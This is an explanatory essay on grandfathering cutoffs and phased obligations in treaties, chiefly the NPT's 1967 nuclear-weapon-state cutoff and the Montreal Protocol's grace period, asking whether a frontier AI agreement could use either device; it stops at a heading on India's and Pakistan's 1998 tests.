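# Grandfathering cutoffs and phased obligations in treaties, and whether an AI agreement could use them

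## Two ways a treaty can treat its members unequally

Most treaties impose the same obligations on every member, but some set up a two-tier order, in which two classes of member have different rights or duties. Drafters have two main ways to do this. A grandfathering cutoff gives lasting special status to states that had taken a specified action by a fixed date. A phased obligation eventually binds every party, but it starts later or tightens more slowly for some, giving them a grace period. The best-known examples are the cutoff in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the grace period in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer.

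The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) divides its members by a single past event. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and opens its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, the treaty affirms every member's right to civil nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for this. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain"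 between haves and have-nots.

Nearly every state has joined the treaty. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), counts 191, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined. The treaty has no category for states that gain the capability after the cutoff date, so these three could join only by giving up their arsenals, as NTI points out. The treaty is also under strain. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate dispute was largely over a sentence about Iran and had little to do with the cutoff. Six months later, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according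 to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol sets a timetable for its parties, 197 states and the European Union, to cut and then end their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone. Each party measures its cuts against a baseline, its own production or use in some past period. UNEP's text of *Article 5* let a developing country delay its compliance by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs" if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. The same article makes the compliance of these countries, known as Article 5 parties, depend on money and technology from richer members. A Multilateral Fund that dates from 1991 gives them financial and technical help, according to the Earth.org explainer *What Is the Montreal Protocol*.

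### Why negotiators write unequal duties

The states negotiating a treaty rarely start as equals. When the United States tabled its first draft of a non-proliferation treaty in August 1965, five states had already tested a bomb. Their signatures mattered most, and they would not have signed a treaty that made them disarm on signing. The pressing fear was that more states would get the bomb. President Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. A secret Defense Department memorandum from the month before had listed eight countries, including Canada, Sweden and West Germany, that would probably be able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years. The UN General Assembly had already outlined separate obligations for the two groups in a unanimous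 1961 resolution, under which states with nuclear weapons would not pass them on and states without them would not make or receive them.

Some states could give up what a treaty bans but need more time to do it. In the 1980s, rich countries used CFCs widely in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. A poor country where few households owned a refrigerator had done little of the damage to the ozone layer, and it stood to lose a cheap technology just as its people began to afford it. The per-head threshold in Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol roughly identifies the countries in that position.

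A treaty also binds only the states that join it. A large country outside the Montreal Protocol could have gone on making CFCs and undone other countries' cuts, so the lighter duties were partly a way to get such countries to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered inducements, but to the states with the heavier duties, which gave up the option of a bomb in return for promises about civil nuclear technology and disarmament talks.

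Treating members unequally risks a treaty's legitimacy, which is the belief, or the justified claim, that a rule deserves obedience apart from force or reward. Even a state that the treaty favours may not accept it as legitimate. China refused to sign the NPT in 1968, saying it was discriminatory, although China was one of the five states with special status under the treaty. It did not join until 1992.

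### Where "grandfathering" comes from

The term "grandfathering" comes from voting laws that discriminated against Black men in the US South. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. After Reconstruction, the period of federal control over the defeated South, ended in 1877, white politicians there looked for ways around the amendment. A literacy test would keep many Black men from voting, but it would also exclude white men who could not read. North Carolina therefore amended its constitution in 1900 to exempt from the test any man who could have voted on 1 January 1867, or whose ancestor could, provided he registered before 1 December 1908. According to NCpedia's *grandfather clause*, the state chose the 1867 date because it came before any federal ban on racial discrimination, when very few Black men could vote. Seven southern states adopted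 such clauses between 1895 and 1910, according to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *grandfather clause* (2024). *Grandfather clause* (2022), on the etymology site Wordorigins, traces the phrase to a Charlotte newspaper of 7 February 1899.

The text of the clauses did not mention race. Oklahoma's version set its cutoff at 1 January 1866, and only 57 of the state's 55,684 Black residents met the standard, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *American Constitutionalism*. Du Bois (1915), in *The Grandfather Clause*, called the device "hereditary privilege". The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Oklahoma clause in 1915, and its reasoning is relevant to cutoffs of any sort. The justices found no reason for choosing that date other than a wish to bring back the conditions that the Fifteenth Amendment had ended.

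A past date can have a more decent reason behind it. By 1919 an article in a Michigan engineering magazine was recommending a "grandfather's clause" for engineer licensing laws, so that new requirements would not cause hardship for people already in the profession. Today the word has roughly that meaning, an exemption based on prior status.

Trade law acquired a grandfather clause in 1947. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was a deal to lower tariffs and stop governments from replacing them with other barriers. Eight governments, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and France, undertook to apply it from the start of 1948 under a provisional protocol dated 30 October 1947. Part II of the agreement holds many of the rules on how a country may treat imports, and the protocol required governments to apply it only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing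 legislation". A country could therefore keep older laws that broke those rules. According to the World Trade Organization's legal history, *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, the drafters expected a fuller charter to replace the agreement soon and did not want to delay the tariff cuts while parliaments rewrote their statutes. The charter never came into force, and the provisional arrangement lasted into the 1990s.

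Over those decades the members narrowed the clause. They decided in 1949 that it covered only laws that left the executive no choice. A panel ruled against Norway's limits on apple and pear imports in 1989 because the 1934 act behind them allowed, but did not require, the king to ban imports. A government could amend an old law as long as the change took it no further from the rules. When the WTO was created, its *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* left the clause out of the terms on which members had joined.

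One exemption survived, for laws that keep foreign-built ships out of commercial traffic between points in a country's own waters, according to a US statement in the WTO's *Five-Year Review of the Exemption Provided Under Paragraph 3 of the GATT* (1999). The law that benefits is the US Jones Act. Under the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, members review the exemption periodically, and a country loses it by making its law less compatible with the trade rules. In 2007, sixty years after the protocol that was supposed to be provisional, Japan complained that the exemption was "a serious deviation" from the WTO's basic principle and that keeping it undermined the credibility of the rules as a whole, according to Lloyd's List's *US faces grilling over Jones Act exemption* (2007).

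### Four drafting devices

A treaty club is the set of states that hold a given status, right or duty under an agreement, and drafters must specify how to tell which states belong. They have used a fixed date, a named list, a threshold with a delay, and a criterion that a state may meet later. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* uses three of these. It sets a cutoff date. It names three governments as depositaries, which keep the treaty's official papers, and it could not enter into force until all three had ratified it. It also gives a veto over amendments to any party that holds a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates.

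| Device | Example | Is the inequality permanent? | Who can change it? | Can an outsider qualify later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. | Yes, unless the parties amend the treaty | A majority of NPT parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA Board | No |
| Named list | The NPT names the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States as depositaries. | The office is permanent; the hold over entry into force ended in 1970 | The same majority, with the same vetoes | No |
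| Threshold with a delay | The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries below 0.3 kilograms per head ten extra years. | No, it ends with the grace period | The Meeting of the Parties, which can revise the timetable | Yes, until 1 January 1999, for a developing country below the threshold |
| Entry by meeting a criterion | An NPT party with a seat on the IAEA Board can veto amendments. | The privilege is permanent, but its holders change | NPT parties by amendment; the IAEA decides who sits on the Board | Yes, by winning a seat |

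In practice, a cutoff date and a list of named states have much the same effect. When the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, its cutoff was already eighteen months in the past, so the five nuclear-weapon states were known and no other government could join them by setting off a bomb. A list need not give a reason for the distinction, but a date at least points to one, which critics can then attack.

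A treaty that protects members' existing laws can give later members the same protection as founders. In 1949 a GATT working party considered holding new members to the founders' cutoff date of 30 October 1947 and concluded that this could be "a considerable obstacle to accession". A new member might have had to amend laws it had passed before its own negotiations ended, which the founders had never had to do. The standard terms of entry therefore protected the laws a new member had on the date of its own accession protocol. Exempting old laws still damaged the common rules, but joining late did not put a country in a lower tier.

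Amendment rules largely determine how long a tier lasts. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block any change to the NPT, including a change to the definition that gives it its status. The Montreal Protocol required a review of the developing countries' situation by 1995 and allowed its members' regular meeting to revise the timetable afterwards. The IAEA Board rule is minor by comparison, but it is the only one of the four provisions that lets a state move both into and out of the privileged tier. A country without nuclear weapons has the same veto over NPT amendments as the United States while it holds a Board seat, and loses that veto when it leaves.

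### The question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers, the parameters, until the model handles text, code or images well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. Training runs on AI chips, processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and a large training run occupies many thousands of them for weeks or months. Some developers keep the parameters to themselves and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and developers cannot recall the copies. States that wanted to limit frontier AI by treaty would have to decide how to treat the countries that were ahead when they signed. They could give those countries a lasting status, as the NPT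 does and as some drafted AI agreements would, or they could eventually bind everyone to the same duties but let some countries start later, as the Montreal Protocol does. Whether either plan could work before the capability spreads further, and how much it would weaken the treaty's legitimacy, depends a good deal on how the two older treaties have fared.

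## How the nuclear treaty fixed its weapon states at five

The negotiators of the NPT accepted early on that states with nuclear weapons and states without them would have different duties, but took longer to agree how to tell the two apart. The UN resolution of 1961 had referred to "the States at present possessing nuclear weapons", according to an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That wording was adequate for a resolution but not for a treaty that would take in new members for decades, because "at present" would mean something different each time a government joined.

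Most of the drafting took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Its members were five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned ones, and the American and Soviet delegates were co-chairmen. France did not take its seat, and China was not a member.

### A blank where the date should be

Shaker (1980), who had been an Egyptian delegate to the Geneva committee, traces the definition through successive drafts in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, defined a "nuclear State" as one "possessing independent power to use nuclear weapons as of" a date left blank. The word "independent" was probably chosen because Washington still hoped for a NATO nuclear force shared by several allies, with an American veto over its use. West Germany could have taken part in such a force and still counted as non-nuclear.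 An American revision of March 1966 still left the date blank, but changed the test to "controlling" nuclear weapons and the label to "nuclear-weapon State". The label changed because India's delegate had pointed out that countries with large civil nuclear programmes were hardly "non-nuclear".

The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 did not define which states counted as nuclear. It gave one set of duties to parties "possessing nuclear weapons" and another to parties "not possessing" them. Britain's delegate objected that, without a base date, a government could delay ratifying until it had built a bomb and then join as a possessor. The delegate also objected that possession could mean mere custody, so a country looking after someone else's weapons might count as a nuclear state. This second objection was a practical concern because the United States kept warheads on the territory of its NATO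 allies.

Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967, with the blank cutoff date filled in as 1 January 1967. To count as a nuclear-weapon state, a country now had to have "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device by then, whereas under the earlier American draft it only had to control one. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) explained to foreign governments that the date closely followed the General Assembly's appeal, late in 1966, for all states to do nothing that would help nuclear weapons spread during the talks.

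Unlike Oklahoma's choice of 1866, the treaty's date rested on a public warning. The warning does not explain much, though, because any date in the nearly three years after China's first test in October 1964 would have picked out the same five states. It mattered more that the date had already passed. In *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet diplomat who took part in many such talks, links the definition to a worry from the negotiations that a country might build a bomb after the treaty took effect and then qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The co-chairmen never changed the definition's wording again.

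### Made, exploded, and before 1967

A state must meet every part of the definition to qualify. The requirement to have made a device resolved the British worry about custody, since a country that only hosts or guards another's weapons has not made any. Ukraine and Byelorussia, though Soviet republics, had their own seats at the United Nations and could have signed the treaty themselves. Timerbaev reports that the Soviet leadership decided against it because joining as nuclear powers would have increased the number of such powers, while joining as non-nuclear states would have put all the republics' nuclear activity under international control. Both joined in the 1990s, after independence.

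A state must also have exploded a device, so an untested bomb does not count. Shaker mentions an earlier rival proposal whose criterion was a government's decision to build or otherwise possess a bomb. But a government can hide a decision more easily than a nuclear explosion. South Africa later built a few devices, never exploded one, and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It would also have missed the cutoff date. A country with a finished but untested bomb on the last day of 1966 would have failed only the explosion requirement, and testing the bomb later would not have qualified it.

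The date leaves one gap, which Shaker calls hypothetical. A state that had secretly made and exploded a device before 1967, undetected, could announce the test years later and claim nuclear-weapon status. One delegate in Geneva noticed the problem in September 1967. He said that the definition in effect limited the class to the five powers then *known* to have exploded a device. No sixth state has made such a claim.

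A state that gains a nuclear capability after the cutoff date can still join the treaty by depositing a document with one of the three depositary governments, and Shaker thought that only a joint refusal by all three could keep it out. But it would join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, legally bound not to make nuclear weapons even though it already had them. Shaker saw two ways to resolve this conflict, a halt to production or an amendment to the treaty, and considered both far-fetched. He added that India's 1974 explosion had so far supported his view. The American negotiators understood the effect of the cutoff. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, confirmed to a Senate hearing that the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state would exclude any nation that acquired a nuclear capability after the date.

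### Four kinds of state, or two

In February 1966 Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden in Geneva, had proposed a finer division into four kinds of state: the nuclear superpowers, other powers with some nuclear weapons, states that could build them, and states that definitely could not. She wondered whether one treaty could cover such different situations. Sweden belonged to the third group.

The treaty ended up with two classes, most likely for practical reasons. The 1961 resolution and both superpowers' first drafts had used two. A separate class for states on the threshold would have required the committee to decide which states belonged in it, and West Germany, Japan and India would all have cared about the decision. Those states could also have asked for lighter duties, even though they were the ones it was most important to stop. The central promise, not to make a bomb, is also hard to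 divide into grades.

The NPT's two categories treat Britain's arsenal the same as America's, and a country with dozens of reactors the same as a country with none. Shaker points out that the treaty also turned the division into a legal one. Before it, the nuclear powers had been a group in fact but not in law, and the partial test ban of 1963 imposed the same duties on all its members. Japan's delegate at the UN remarked that the distinction would disappear only when every state had eliminated its nuclear weapons.

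### The lock on amendments

A latecomer that wanted full status would have to get the definition changed, and Article VIII makes that very difficult. Any party may propose an amendment, but the depositaries have to call a conference only if a third of the parties (64 of 191) ask for one. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, not just of those attending, which means at least 96. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA Board, so each of them has a veto. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment. A state with a veto can therefore block an amendment by voting against it or, later, by not ratifying it.

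Under the August 1967 draft, an amendment that met these requirements would have bound every party, including those that had voted against it. Romania objected in October 1967, and the co-chairmen gave way. In the final text, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. This protects small countries from new duties they never accepted. It also means that, even after a successful amendment, some parties could be bound by the new text and others by the old one, as Timerbaev notes. Some parties might then recognize a sixth nuclear-weapon state while others did not.

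Several non-nuclear countries opposed the amendment procedure. They saw amendments as a way to reduce the discrimination in the treaty, but the procedure gave control over any such change to the states that benefited from that discrimination. Timerbaev defends the procedure, arguing that easy amendments would have weakened the whole bargain. The US was more optimistic in its note of August 1967, which assured governments that amendments and a review conference "would meet any need for adjustment of the treaty to changing conditions".

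Only nuclear-weapon states that are parties to the treaty have the veto. France and China met the definition from the start but had no veto until they joined in the 1990s, more than twenty years later.

### What each class owes

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand nuclear explosives to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | Must not make or receive nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them |
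| III | No duty to accept inspection; may export nuclear material and special equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful use only if inspections follow | Must accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use; the same rule on exports |
| IV | A right to civil nuclear energy, and a duty to help others with it where able | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament | The same |

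Article I required the five to give up fairly little. The United States had never been willing to give up control of its weapons, as Shaker observes, though it did have to drop its plan for a shared NATO force. Some critics at the time called the article redundant. They argued that if no other country was allowed to receive a bomb, there was no need to forbid the five to hand one over, and the non-nuclear states could have made the treaty among themselves. Shaker rejects this argument because the nuclear powers took on further duties in other articles.

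Article I also has gaps. Its ban on assistance covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, so one nuclear power may still help another design warheads, as the United States had helped Britain. The treaty also does not define a nuclear weapon. In March 1966 the Americans left a blank for that definition too, and they never filled it. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told senators that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the missiles or aircraft that carry them, and the Soviet side raised no objection.

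Inspections caused the most trouble among America's allies. In September 1967 the West German and Italian ambassadors to NATO called the latest Soviet text on inspections discriminatory, according to the US official history in the State Department's files. Canada's representative said his government could accept the imbalance if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to inspections of their own civil plants. President Johnson made this offer in December 1967, excluding only activities directly linked to national security, and Britain followed within days. The Soviet Union made no such offer at the time. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had already told Rusk that the idea was unrelated to the treaty's subject.

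All five eventually signed inspection agreements, Britain in 1978 and China last, in 1989. The IAEA could afford to visit only a very small number of their sites. Timerbaev says the offers helped answer the charge of discrimination, but a voluntary arrangement that inspectors rarely use is much less demanding than the duty in Article III.

### What the others got in return

The early drafts offered the non-nuclear states very little. In April 1967 Henry Owen, head of the State Department's policy planning council, warned that these states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), published for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes his memorandum. A month later Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the head of the US arms control agency that the treaty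 "should lead to disarmament rather than just a weapons freeze". Yet the identical drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an aim rather than an obligation.

Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, set out to change that on 19 September 1967, in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967). He praised the draft and said that his amendments would not alter its essential features. He wanted to turn intentions expressed in the preamble into legal duties. He argued that countries that permanently gave up certain experiments should, in fair exchange, have a right to whatever scientific benefits came from them.

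He made four main proposals, and all four left a mark on the treaty.

The August draft recognised a right to exchange information on civil nuclear energy. Castañeda proposed that advanced countries should have "the duty to contribute according to their ability" to its development elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected the word "duty" but agreed that parties in a position to help "shall also cooperate". At Nigeria's suggestion, they also undertook to "facilitate" the exchange of equipment, materials and information. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the non-nuclear states were extracting somewhat too much in return for their signatures.

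In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with peaceful nuclear explosions. Because the charges are also bombs, the treaty bans them for non-nuclear-weapon states. Castañeda said that these states could give up the right to set off such charges only if they kept the benefits, which Article V promises them at a low price excluding research costs. They never benefited from the promise. The United States ended its own programme in 1973, the Soviet Union carried out 124 such explosions before it stopped in 1988, and no country ever formally asked for the service.

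Latin American states signed a treaty in February 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. Castañeda wanted the main text of the NPT to include the right to make such treaties. That right became Article VII, and African and South Pacific states later created their own nuclear-weapon-free zones.

**Disarmament** was the most contested of the four. Castañeda conceded that a demand for specific cuts in the near future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. He said the nuclear powers could not promise to reach agreements with one another, but they could promise to try. He therefore proposed that "each nuclear-weapon State" negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", to end all nuclear tests, stop making nuclear weapons, destroy the stockpiles and remove weapons and their delivery systems from national arsenals. He called this an "imperfect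 obligation" because it carried no sanctions. Canada's delegate found the wording clearer and more specific than the preamble.

The superpowers accepted the idea but removed much of the detail. A State Department telegram to the US mission at NATO shows the revised version, which the co-chairmen put into the draft of January 1968. It drops the list of measures and the call for speed and perseverance. It also imposes the duty on "each of the Parties", so a country without a single reactor has the same obligation to negotiate as the United States. In February, the co-chairmen strengthened the text slightly at Sweden's request. They added that the arms race should end "at an early date" and that the parties should negotiate on *nuclear* disarmament, where the January text had only "disarmament".

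Other attempts to strengthen the article failed. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to accept concrete measures within five years. The Soviet Union refused at a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in March 1968, saying this would wreck cooperation on the treaty. But at the end of May a Soviet negotiator sounded out the Americans about restoring some of the detail, including the destruction of stockpiles. The Americans objected, and he dropped the matter.

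Mexico also made some procedural proposals, with less success. It asked for two non-nuclear states to be among the depositaries and got none. It wanted sixty countries to ratify before the treaty came into force, so that states without nuclear weapons would carry more weight. The co-chairmen chose forty, plus the three depositaries.

Other countries secured two ways to revisit the subject. The August draft had provided for a single review conference after five years, and Sweden's amendment allowed a majority of parties to call another every five years after that. Italy, West Germany and Switzerland did not want a treaty without an end date. They secured a provision that the parties would decide after 25 years how long the treaty should continue, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent.

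Washington and Moscow made these concessions mainly because they needed votes, as Burr shows. They were also able to promise talks on disarmament because a full test ban and a halt to the production of bomb material had already been proposed. The resulting bargain was uneven, because an inspector can measure whether plutonium has gone missing from a reactor in Japan but nobody can measure good faith in a negotiation. The promise of talks was mainly of political value. Burr quotes Matthew Harries, a scholar of the treaty, who argues that it made clear the inequality "was intended to be temporary". This gave the non-nuclear states lasting grounds for complaint. Timerbaev records that three of the first five review conferences ended without a final document because the parties could not agree whether the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the bargain.

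### The vote, and the objections of India and France

The treaty went to the General Assembly in April 1968. Mexico and other Latin American countries pressed for more changes, and the United States only partly succeeded in preventing them. The Assembly approved the text on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. The countries that abstained included India, France, Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and Spain. There was a good deal of reluctance even among the majority. Japan's delegate had said that the treaty would lack a moral basis if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament. More than sixty countries signed the treaty on 1 July, but Japan, Italy and West Germany did not.

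One of India's several objections concerned peaceful explosions. India's delegate told the Geneva committee in June 1967 that Switzerland did not make motor cars but would hardly sign away the right to make them. He said India would much rather import peaceful nuclear devices, but by its own choice and not because of a ban. Both India and Brazil also feared that the technological gap would widen if they had to depend on the nuclear powers for such devices. Brazil proposed amendments that would have let non-nuclear states build peaceful explosives, and only India sympathised. Most delegations accepted the American view that nobody could learn to make a peaceful nuclear explosive without also learning to make a bomb. They were right about the physics, and Shaker doubted that anyone could ever invent a nuclear charge that would not work as a weapon. India's argument that the choice should be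 its own does not depend on the physics, but it applies to any treaty with unequal duties, whether or not peaceful explosions are at issue.

India also worried about its security. Declassified US papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describe it as having "China at her back". China had the bomb, had not signed the treaty, and would count as a nuclear-weapon state if it ever did, while India would have to renounce nuclear weapons for good. Chet Holifield, a US congressman, thought a joint or parallel American and Soviet guarantee to India was "probably essential", according to a memorandum by Foster, the director of the US arms control agency. The US government considered the subject too complex for the treaty. The Security Council dealt with it separately in a resolution a week after the Assembly's vote, but the resolution did not satisfy India.

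France objected to the treaty even though it would have been one of the five recognized weapon states. President de Gaulle regarded the Geneva committee as a propaganda exercise and wanted the five nuclear powers to negotiate directly, which the others would not accept. Timerbaev attributes France's refusal to join, like China's, mainly to a belief that Washington and Moscow had settled the treaty between themselves and were setting up a nuclear duopoly. The two governments had left room for France to join, and had even agreed that it could then become a depositary.

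France could have joined the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state but chose not to, although it did not want nuclear weapons to spread. Its delegate told the UN General Assembly on 12 June 1968 that France would not sign but would behave exactly like the states that did. This was an easy promise for a nuclear power, because Article I only barred it from helping other states get nuclear weapons. India would have had to give up the option of building a bomb to make the same promise.

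## States that acquired nuclear weapons after the cutoff

In the 58 years since the NPT opened for signature, no country that acquired nuclear weapons after the cutoff has legally become a nuclear-weapon state. In practice, though, other governments have considerably changed how they treat Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and not in the same direction for each. The United States stopped asking Israel about its weapons. India can buy foreign reactors and uranium. Pakistan has sought similar treatment without getting it, and North Korea still faces demands to disarm.

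### Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified American papers. That was close to the cutoff date, but an untested device did not count.

American officials concluded only in 1968 and 1969 that Israel was about to have a nuclear bomb, and they disagreed about what to do. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to use the delivery of Phantom fighter jets as leverage. In an even tougher Pentagon memorandum of March 1969, *Stopping the Introduction of Nuclear Weapons Into the Middle East*, Earle (1969) proposed demanding that Israel halt certain nuclear and missile work, give private assurances and eventually sign the NPT.

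President Nixon let his officials question Israel but would not let them withhold the jets. On 29 July 1969 they asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what Israel meant by its pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, whether it would sign the NPT, and what it intended to do about missiles, but he gave no answers that day. Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, met Nixon on 26 September. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest Meir promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare one or let one become visible. After the meeting, the White House stopped pressing Israel.

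On 7 October, Rabin formally answered that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the treaty after its November election, and would not deploy strategic missiles until 1972. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that Washington could now claim to have Israel's assurance that it would "remain a non-nuclear state as defined in the NPT". He thought this amounted to privately accepting the treaty's main obligation. Read literally, the assurance committed Israel to much less, because the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a nuclear device before 1967. Israel could therefore have nuclear weapons without breaking its promise.

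In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House soon ended the secret annual American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona. The visits had not revealed much, and the July 1969 team reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. As late as 1975 the State Department would not tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although US intelligence was convinced of it.

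Israel is still outside the NPT, so the treaty neither forbids its weapons nor gives them legal status. Much of the damage from the 1969 understanding has been to the treaty itself. Arab members objected to Israel's position. According to the Arms Control Association, the 1995 conference called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction to win their support for making the treaty permanent. The United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposal for talks on creating that zone.

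### India's 1974 explosion and the threat to withhold supplies

India tested a nuclear device underground at Pokhran on 18 May 1974 and publicly called the test peaceful. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. However, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the test broke India's promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes.

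India's 1974 nuclear test came at a bad time for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had been in force for only four years. Italy, Japan and South Korea had signed the treaty but not ratified it. All three ratified by June 1976. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) draws on declassified diplomatic papers and attributes their ratifications largely to threats from their nuclear suppliers.

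At first, India's test hindered ratification. In Italy, a collection of essays, one calling for an Italian bomb, helped start weeks of argument in the press. Senior Italian diplomats wanted to delay ratifying the treaty or avoid ratifying it altogether. In Japan, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said publicly in June 1974 that his government was seriously reconsidering whether to ratify.

The United States had also not been pressing other countries to join the treaty, on Nixon's orders since February 1969. In January 1972 Nixon even told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan "might take its time", which would keep any potential enemy worried. Five days after the Indian explosion, Kissinger ordered a review of this policy. By August his officials were proposing to make nuclear supplies depend on membership, with Italy and Japan as the main targets.

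Canada pressed Italy to ratify the treaty more bluntly than the United States did. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, his delegation said it would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium once Italy had ratified. The Americans mostly hinted, as when Fred Ikle, head of the US arms control agency, warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might make nuclear cooperation and credits harder to get if Italy stayed out. Italy then asked for a waiver that would have brought its European inspection agreement into force without ratification, but its partners refused. Italy ratified on 2 May 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told one of his ambassadors that the countries supplying Italy's uranium had "unmistakably conditioned" deliveries on ratification.

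O'Mahoney's dates suggest that South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of pressure from Canada. The Canadian cabinet decided in December 1974 to sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified, and the foreign minister put the condition in a letter on 6 January 1975. South Korean ministers agreed on 23 January to recommend accepting it. By 26 February a Canadian diplomat had heard in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. Many historians instead credit the US Congress, because a senator moved to hold up a reactor loan on 7 March and Seoul ratified on 23 April. South Korea's secret weapons programme continued after ratification, until December 1976.

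The Japanese case is less clear. Word of Nixon's advice to Sato had spread, and opponents of the treaty in the ruling party argued that Washington did not really want Japan to ratify. The United States had also just offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, so it was hard to believe that supplies depended on membership. To correct both impressions, American officials repeatedly assured Tokyo that they wanted ratification, and told Egypt and Israel that the reactors would come with inspection of every nuclear site in the country. Israel then backed away from the offer, perhaps to keep inspectors out of Dimona. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976, after a government representative had told parliament that tighter export rules would hurt the country's nuclear industry if Japan stayed out of the treaty. Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections in the same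 period, so supplies were not its only concern.

O'Mahoney's account conflicts with a statistical study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that belonging to the NPT either made no difference to a country's chances of getting civil nuclear help or reduced them. The two findings may be compatible. In all three of O'Mahoney's cases the country ratified, so no supplier had to carry out its threat, and a count of actual deals and refusals would miss the effect of the threats. But O'Mahoney chose countries that ratified, so these cases cannot show how often such threats fail. India itself was never likely to join the treaty.

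Supplier governments also began meeting in London in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and they published common export guidelines in 1978. Speaking for the group, Tropepi (2026) explained in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that the guidelines are voluntary and that each government applies them through its own laws. In 1992 the suppliers adopted a much stricter rule, under which a non-nuclear-weapon state, as the NPT defines it, could buy most nuclear goods only if it opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. The NPT's 1967 cutoff now determined which states could buy a reactor without opening every site, as well as which could lawfully have nuclear weapons. India would not open its weapons sites, so the rule shut it out of most of the world's nuclear trade.

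### The 1998 tests and resolution 1172

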